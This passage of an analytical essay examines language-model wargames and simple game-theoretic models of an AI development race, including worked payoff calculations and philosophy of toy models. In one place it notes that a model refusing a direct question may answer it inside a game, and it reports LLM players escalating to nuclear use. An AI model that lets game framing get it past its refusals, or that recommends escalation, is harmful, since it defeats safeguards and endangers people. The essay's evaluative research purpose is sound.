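| 2 | Red got new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
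| 3 | Red got the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

Giving the players extra weapons made no visible difference to escalation, but giving them an objective did. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the aims a game gives its players rather than from the models' dispositions. In a War on the Rocks essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the training data, which contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis.

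League and Dawson admit that they can't decide between these explanations from a few runs of each version. If "a few" means three, seeing no nuclear use in any of them is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. Unlike in Payne's game, players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and in the first two versions they had no set goals. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

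Language models can answer this question because they can play many games at little cost. An experimenter could vary whether Red has an objective, whether players choose from a menu or reply in free text, and which of three models is used, which makes twelve combinations. With 30 games of each, or 360 in total, finding no nuclear use in a combination would suggest a true rate below about 10%. The factors may well interact, so that an objective leads to war only for some models or only with a menu. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses a deliberately simple three-player game and changes only the rule that decides who bears the losses, so it can attribute any change in behaviour to that rule.

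The effects of the prompt and the scenario are hard to separate because a language model receives every rule as text. Adding Red's objective changed both the game and the prompt, so the experimenter would have to word the objective in several ways and check that the effect remains. Varying the scenario also matters, because CSIS points out that human designers tend to choose starting conditions that lead to war.

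### Five ways to fail

In their position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) object most to open-ended games, in which a model's words determine both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the game. They name five failure modes, and the games above help show what each could look like in practice:

| Failure mode | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials present a choice they had already made as the finding of a neutral simulation |
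| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can tell why the umpire ruled that a blockade worked |
| Role collapse | A model told to play a harsh government drifts back to its usual helpful manner |
| Escalation through adjudication | The players are cautious, but the umpire keeps describing events that make the crisis worse |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The players repeat familiar moves, so the game never surprises anyone |

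DeepSeek's model may have shown role collapse in the company simulation, where it kept becoming more transparent and democratic than its instructions implied. The developers didn't know why, but thought their own rules might have encouraged it. The last failure undermines Schelling's main reason for playing games, because a thousand games that follow two patterns are unlikely to contain a move the analyst would never have imagined.

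Matlin and Riedl call for an auditable safety case before any such game informs planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it. They say ordinary benchmarks can't provide that evidence.

Requiring a safety case for games played by language models seems right if a government wants to base a decision on them, but too strict if a researcher is looking for ideas. One could object that this is a double standard, since RAND's games with people inform policy without a safety case and also have opaque rulings and leading scenarios. But the people in those games can explain themselves afterwards. Readers can also see that a report based on four discussions is a report of opinions, whereas they may treat ten thousand automated games as data even if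 every game repeats the same mistake.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sets a higher standard for stronger claims. An exploratory finding needs checks with different prompts, random seeds and models. A claim about what causes a pattern also needs to be tested in plausible alternative versions of the simulation, and a claim about policy needs broader coverage and greater precision. By this standard, League and Dawson's result is a good hypothesis. The company simulation doesn't yet meet even the standard for an exploratory finding, although its developers did try different models and weights.

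### Stress tests and pilot studies

Panda and Reddie think that calling these games wargames is a category error, because a wargame is a way of studying how people think. In their view, researchers can learn about models from games between models, but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

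This objection doesn't apply when the model is what is being studied. If a defence ministry plans to use an AI adviser, a simulated crisis can show how that adviser behaves under pressure, and nobody has to assume that its answers represent a human leader's. Matlin and Riedl consider this the proper use of open-ended wargames today. One game in which the adviser recommends a first strike without good reason is enough to reveal a fault, but a hundred games without such a recommendation don't show that the adviser is safe. The test also has to use the same model, instructions and tools that the ministry will use, since a model that refuses to answer a question asked directly may answer it in a game.

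Language models can also help researchers prepare experiments on people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that the remaining difficulties are tractable, and Pham and colleagues cite them for the view that such simulations are most defensible in pilot and exploratory studies. Before recruiting 93 groups for each version of Intelligence Rising, its organisers could have models play it to find ambiguous rules, options that nobody would choose and victory conditions that decide the game in advance.

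Using the models to choose which experiment to run would be riskier. If Fernández Domingos and Han had piloted their race with GPT-5.4-nano, they would have found that players hardly respond to a rival's last move. They might then have stopped showing players that move and missed the clearest pattern in the human data.

Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the models to people first. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) built agents using human data from a few related games, then used them to predict people's first moves in a random sample of 1,500 new games. They registered the experiments in advance. On average, the agents predicted play better than game-theoretic equilibria or the same kind of agent without the human data. This is good evidence that a model can predict people in games it hasn't seen, but it covers only first moves, and in the race game most of the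 differences between versions appeared later. The same method could be used to predict how the volunteers' race would go at a maximum risk of 30%, which nobody has yet run.

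## When does a model show something that prose would miss?

Anyone who builds a model of AI competition should be able to explain why a written argument wouldn't be enough. People who defend very simple models usually start with Schelling's model of housing.

### Schelling's coins

In a 1978 book, Schelling asked readers to draw an 8 × 8 grid and scatter dimes and pennies over it, leaving some squares empty. The coins represent two groups of people, such as black and white residents. A coin counts as content if at least a third of the coins on the surrounding squares are of its own type. The reader moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continues until no coin has to move. The board usually ends up divided into blocks of dimes and blocks of pennies, even though every coin would have been content in a well-mixed neighbourhood. Sugden reports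 in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that he repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

The reason is a chain reaction. A penny with eight neighbours, three of them pennies, stays because 37.5% of its neighbours are its own type. If one of those three moves away, only two of the remaining seven are pennies, or 29%, so this penny has to move too. Its departure leaves other pennies nearby with fewer neighbours of their own type, and it settles where pennies were already numerous.

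Before Schelling's model, people widely believed that segregation required racist preferences, according to Grüne-Yanoff's *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, although the model's result is easy to follow afterwards. Schelling made only a modest claim for the model. He wrote that a very simple demonstration can discredit a statement beginning "It stands to reason that", because the statement may be true and still not follow from reason alone. "It stands to reason that rivals will race" is one such statement.

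### How can an unrealistic model teach anything?

No city is a grid of 64 squares, so philosophers and economists have argued about what the coins can tell anyone about Chicago.

Grüne-Yanoff's standard is the easiest for a model to meet. People learn from a model if it gives them a good reason to change their confidence in some claim about the world. A model can do this without resembling any real city if the claim is that something is impossible or has only one possible cause. A policymaker who thought that only racism could divide a city might choose different policies after seeing the coins. Someone who had never believed that would learn nothing from them, so what people learn from a model depends partly on what they already believed.

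The possibility also has to be consistent with what we already know. Schelling supported his assumption about mild preferences with examples from restaurants, clubs and classrooms. A race game would be less convincing if its result depended on companies knowing each other's exact progress, because real companies hide theirs.

Sugden thinks that a model can support claims about what probably happens, not only what could. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden treats Schelling's grid as one more city, an invented one. How far we can trust the inference depends on how credible that city is, in the way that a realistic novel can be credible because its characters behave as such people would, even though the events never happened. The model's assumptions have to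 fit each other and what we know about real causes. If players calculate perfectly in one part of a model and follow crude habits in another, for no clear reason, readers may suspect that the modeller chose the mixture to get a particular result.

This standard is hard to meet for AI competition. Most people have been outnumbered at a table, but nobody has run a company that is a month from superintelligence. Schelling also had real segregation to explain. Because the same pattern appears on his grid and in cities, it is reasonable to suspect the same cause in both. Modellers of a race to superintelligence have no real outcome to compare with their results, so their conclusions depend entirely on whether their assumptions are right.

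Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, define a model as "a story with a specified structure" and distinguish approximations from caricatures. Someone who uses a model as an approximation relies on its assumptions being close enough to the truth to make its conclusions roughly true. A caricature deliberately exaggerates one feature, even to the point of distortion. The safe–unsafe race game is a caricature because real laboratories don't choose between exactly two speeds. Gibbard and Varian want a caricature's conclusions to hold even when the exaggerated feature is changed.

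Sugden finds this incomplete, because a caricature exaggerates features its subject already has, and nobody could turn the city of Norwich into a checkerboard by exaggerating it. Schelling made the checkerboard up. Likewise, the 0.2 chance that the race ends after each round doesn't exaggerate anything about real laboratories.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that the purpose of an extremely simple model depends on whether a well-tested theory supports it. A model of the Sun and a single planet leaves out every other planet, but it uses Newton's laws, so it can help people understand how the Earth actually moves. They call this an embedded toy model. Schelling's model is autonomous, meaning that no such theory supports it, and they argue that some autonomous models are best read as showing how something could happen. Race games are also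 autonomous. Game theory supplies the method for solving them, but its record as a theory of behaviour is far weaker than that of Newton's laws as a theory of motion. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers, for example, raced more than half the time even at the highest risk.

*It's not a game* takes the opposite view, that a toy model can be an accurate representation if people interpret it properly, because it trades precision for generality. A defender of the race game could then say that it accurately represents a general tendency, such as companies having less reason to race when they would suffer the disaster themselves. The defender could add that only a careless reader would take the 1.5 steps literally, but would still need evidence that the tendency exists outside the game.

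### Ideas that economists lost for want of a model

None of this explains why Schelling couldn't have made his point in prose, without the coins. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning would not need models, since models only draw conclusions from what we already believe. The case for models is that people reasoning in prose make mistakes, and Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* describes a serious one.

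In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a country can stay poor because no industry will modernise alone. A large new shoe factory would probably lose money by itself, but it could succeed if many other industries modernised at the same time, because their better-paid workers would buy more shoes. Economists called this the Big Push. The argument relied on economies of scale, which economists didn't yet know how to include in a model of a whole economy. As they came to expect models, they lost interest in the idea. By the time Krugman was a student in the 1970s, it seemed more meaningless than wrong. Then in 1989 Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny published a model of it, which Krugman condenses to three pages.

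Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 100 workers for each product. With traditional methods, each worker makes one unit, which sells for one traditional wage. A modern factory needs 30 workers to operate at all, plus half a worker for each unit, and has to pay 1.3 times the traditional wage.

| | Units sold | Workers | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factory modernises alone | 100 | 80 | 104 | −4 |
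| All modernise together | 140 | 100 | 130 | +10 |

No factory wants to modernise unless the others do. This is an assurance game where the cooperative choice is to invest rather than to show restraint. The game arises only if the modern wage is between 1.25 and 1.4 times the traditional one. Below that range, each factory modernises without waiting for the others, and above it, modernising is never profitable.

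Krugman points out this dependence on the numbers. Prose accounts had made the trap sound inevitable. The model showed that it might happen, depending on wages and costs, which gives people a reason to measure them. The model also showed that a trap can arise even when firms are rational. Many economists had dismissed the Big Push because they thought rational firms would surely adopt a better technology. The trap also arises without the complicated mixture of culture, short-sighted investors and bad banks that other people had assumed it needed.

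The story is weaker evidence against prose than it first appears, because Rosenstein-Rodan had described the central idea in prose 46 years before the model. His work remained available, but economists neglected it, partly because their profession had stopped accepting arguments without equations. However, his prose did not give the exact condition under which the trap exists.

Krugman also admits that formalising an idea means dropping whatever nobody can yet model. He compares this to the mapping of Africa. Fifteenth-century European maps showed inland cities and rivers, based on travellers' reports, as well as people with mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers raised their standards, they removed the imaginary people but also the real cities and rivers, and the interior stayed blank until explorers with better instruments filled it in. He thinks the loss is usually temporary and that avoiding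 models doesn't prevent it, because prose about a complicated subject relies on metaphors, which are themselves rough models.

A phrase like "arms race" brings assumptions with it, but a writer can mention something without knowing how to put it into an equation. In the safe–unsafe race game, no engineer can resign in protest or tell a journalist what the company is doing. A writer can warn that this might matter, whereas someone who works only with the game has no reason to think of it.

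### Five tests of insight

Taken together, these accounts suggest five things to check before crediting a model with an insight:

1. **The modeller didn't write the result into an assumption.** In Schelling's model, no coin needs a divided board to be content. Burtsev's comparison of three ways to organise AI research does badly here, because global competition reaches AGI first after he gives it more research effort than the others.
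2. **Informed readers didn't expect it.** According to Krugman, even specialists in development had not found the conclusions of the Big Push model obvious.
3. **Once people have seen it, they can explain it in words.** If nobody can, the cause may be a mistake. The programming error in the *AI 2027* forecast produced faster progress than its makers intended, and they had not noticed it.
4. **It survives some change of structure.** Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge of capabilities was surprising and easy to explain, but it often reverses when a small lead no longer guarantees victory.
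5. **It would alter somebody's decision.** Schelling's result might, if a city had planned to end segregation only by changing extreme attitudes.

The other model that Sugden examines comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, which journals rejected three times. The model shows how short a good explanation can be. Suppose that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, but only the owner knows how good it is. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. If their values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the average car on sale is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at any other price, so no cars sell.

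The five tests measure what a model adds to an argument. They don't check its assumptions against evidence, so a result can pass all five and still be wrong about the real world. The second test is also hard to apply, because a result that is easy to explain soon feels like something everyone already knew.

### Writing the prose first

A simple control can help readers judge whether a model shows something that prose would miss. Before running the model, someone writes the best prose argument they can on the same question, in a page or less, and states what result they expect. Readers can then compare the argument with the model. In *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, Aydinonat proposes treating models as arguments, which makes this comparison natural.

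A model that agrees with the prose may add precision but probably not an insight. If the two disagree, one contains a mistake or an assumption that the other lacks, and finding it is the most useful part of comparing them. Often the prose gives no clear prediction because it describes two opposing effects. A model can then show which effect is stronger at which parameter values.

The modeller shouldn't write the prose, because a weak argument would make the model look more useful than it is. A colleague who thinks the model is a waste of time would be a better choice. Several predictions are better than one, and each should be written down before anyone sees the output. Krugman's evidence that people hadn't expected the Big Push result is his own observation of other economists, and a dozen written predictions would have been more convincing.

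### A larger prize in the race game

The safe–unsafe race game can illustrate the control. Suppose the question is what happens when the prize grows. A reasonable prose argument would be:

*The more a company stands to win, the more it will risk to win it. A larger prize should therefore make a company more willing to break away from a rival that is playing safe, and less willing to drop out once both are racing.*

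The calculation that follows uses the rules that Pham and colleagues set out, but it doesn't come from their paper or from Fernández Domingos and Han's. Each company again sticks to one action for an average race of nine rounds. With a prize of B and a maximum risk of p, your average payoff is:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You always play safe** | 9 + B/2 | 5.4 |
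| **You always play unsafe** | (1 − p) × (21.6 + B) | (1 − p) × (18 + B/2) |

Racing against a safe rival pays if p is below what we can call the break-away limit:

1 − (9 + B/2) ÷ (21.6 + B)

Racing against a racing rival pays if p is below the lock-in limit:

1 − 5.4 ÷ (18 + B/2)

| Prize | Break-away limit | Lock-in limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
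| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The prose was right about lock-in, because a larger prize makes a mutual race much harder to leave. But a larger prize also slightly narrows the range of risks in which breaking away is worthwhile, which the prose got wrong.

A check at p = 0.55 confirms this. With no prize, two safe companies earn 9 each, while one that breaks away to race averages 0.45 × 21.6 = 9.7, so it gains by racing. A prize of 100 raises the safe companies' earnings to 59 each and the racer's average to only 0.45 × 121.6 = 54.7, so it loses by racing.

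The prose argument included what a company could win by racing but left out what it already expected to get. Two safe companies tie and get half the prize each, with no risk. If one of them races, it can win the whole prize, but a setback would leave it with nothing. For the prize alone, racing is worth the risk only if the chance of a setback is below 50%. Racing also raises the round earnings from 9 to 21.6, and for those alone it is worth a risk of up to 58%. As the prize grows, the round earnings matter less, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 58% towards 50%.

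When its rival is racing, a safe company gets none of the prize, however large the prize is. A company that also races ties and gets half, unless a setback happens. As the prize grows, only racing therefore becomes more valuable, and the limit rises towards 1.

A larger prize reduces the temptation to break away only at risks above 50%, because each extra unit of prize changes the gain from breaking away by 0.5 − p. At p = 0.3, racing is already worthwhile, and a larger prize makes it more so. The range between the two limits, where trust decides the outcome, grows from 0.58–0.70 with no prize to 0.51–0.92 with a prize of 100.

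### Changing the rule for ties

The surprising half of the result relies on a rule that few readers would question, which is that companies that finish level share the whole prize. Real companies with equally good products might cut their prices and compete part of it away. Suppose each tied company keeps only a third of the prize. At B = 100 the break-away limit is then

1 − (9 + 33.3) ÷ 121.6 = 0.65

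which is higher than the 0.58 for a game with no prize. The direction has reversed, and the prose argument is right after all. The switch happens when each tied company keeps less than 9 ÷ 21.6, or about 42%, of the prize, which means that competition destroys more than a sixth of it.

Adding companies has the same effect. If five companies hold back, each can expect only a fifth of the prize, so each has less to lose by breaking away. Under the five-company rules used earlier, the lock-in limit rises from 0.63 with no prize to 0.77 with a prize of 100.

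So prose had already predicted the part of the result that survives. The claim that a larger prize discourages breaking away fails the test of structure. The more exact claim is that, in the two-company game, a larger prize lowers the break-away limit only if each company can expect more than about 42% of the prize by holding back. This condition is the equivalent of Krugman's shift from "must" to "might". A careful writer might have noticed that safe companies already expect a share, but would probably have needed the algebra to find the 42%.

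This could matter to a government that wanted to calm a race by taxing the winner. Suppose that it cuts the prize from 100 to 10. Under the original rule for ties, the effect depends on the risk and on what the companies are already doing:

- At p = 0.8, companies that are racing now have a reason to stop, because racing against a racer averages 4.6 and playing safe earns 5.4.
- At p = 0.6, companies that are racing keep racing, and would do so even if the tax took the whole prize.
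- At p = 0.55, companies that are holding back now have a reason to break away, though it is worth only about 0.2 units.

Governments should not use this game to set a tax. But an official who had assumed that a smaller prize could only help would have a reason to find out whether the companies were already racing, and how large a share each expected to keep if they tied.

### What an unsurprising model is good for

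Many models would fail the test of surprise by their makers' own account. Abraham and colleagues call the main result of their RAND model "intuitive": countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first seem to exceed the risks.

They give a different and sensible reason for building the model. They want policymakers to have a common basis for separating the risks of the technology itself from the risks that arise from incentives, which countries could reduce by cooperating.

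An intuitive summary can also hide a less intuitive equation, as it did in the RAND report. Someone who wrote down a prediction beforehand would probably have expected racing to be worthwhile as soon as the advantage of being first exceeded the risk. They would have found the difference by comparing this prediction with the equation, which requires the advantage to be more than twice the risk.

Other uses of a model don't require a surprising result. *Why Model?*, a 2008 essay by the agent-based modeler Joshua Epstein, gives sixteen reasons to model other than prediction, including guiding data collection, revealing the most important uncertainties and training practitioners. Hodges's list of uses for a bad model overlaps with Epstein's, and includes keeping data in order and helping people communicate. The prize example guides data collection because it suggests studying how much profit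 remains when two AI companies have almost equally good products. Researchers can study that now, before anyone builds AGI.

Small models are also good for testing methods. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in defence of toy models in neuroscience, describes how researchers used an artificial network with a single hidden neuron to show that switching off one part at a time doesn't give an accurate picture of how a network works. A method that fails on something this simple seems unlikely to work on a brain. Similarly, changing one number at a time in the race game missed a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone could confirm that dilemma by hand, but in a simulation with thousands of lines of code, nobody would have known the right answer to check the method against.

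Expected results can help check a larger simulation. If the simulated companies don't race when racing carries no risk and earns them more, the program probably contains a mistake.

An unsurprising model does harm when it makes a belief seem better supported without adding evidence. An official who already expected a race may feel more certain after reading that a model produced one. But if the official and the model share the same assumptions, Orzack and Sober's objection applies, and their agreement is not further evidence that a race will happen.
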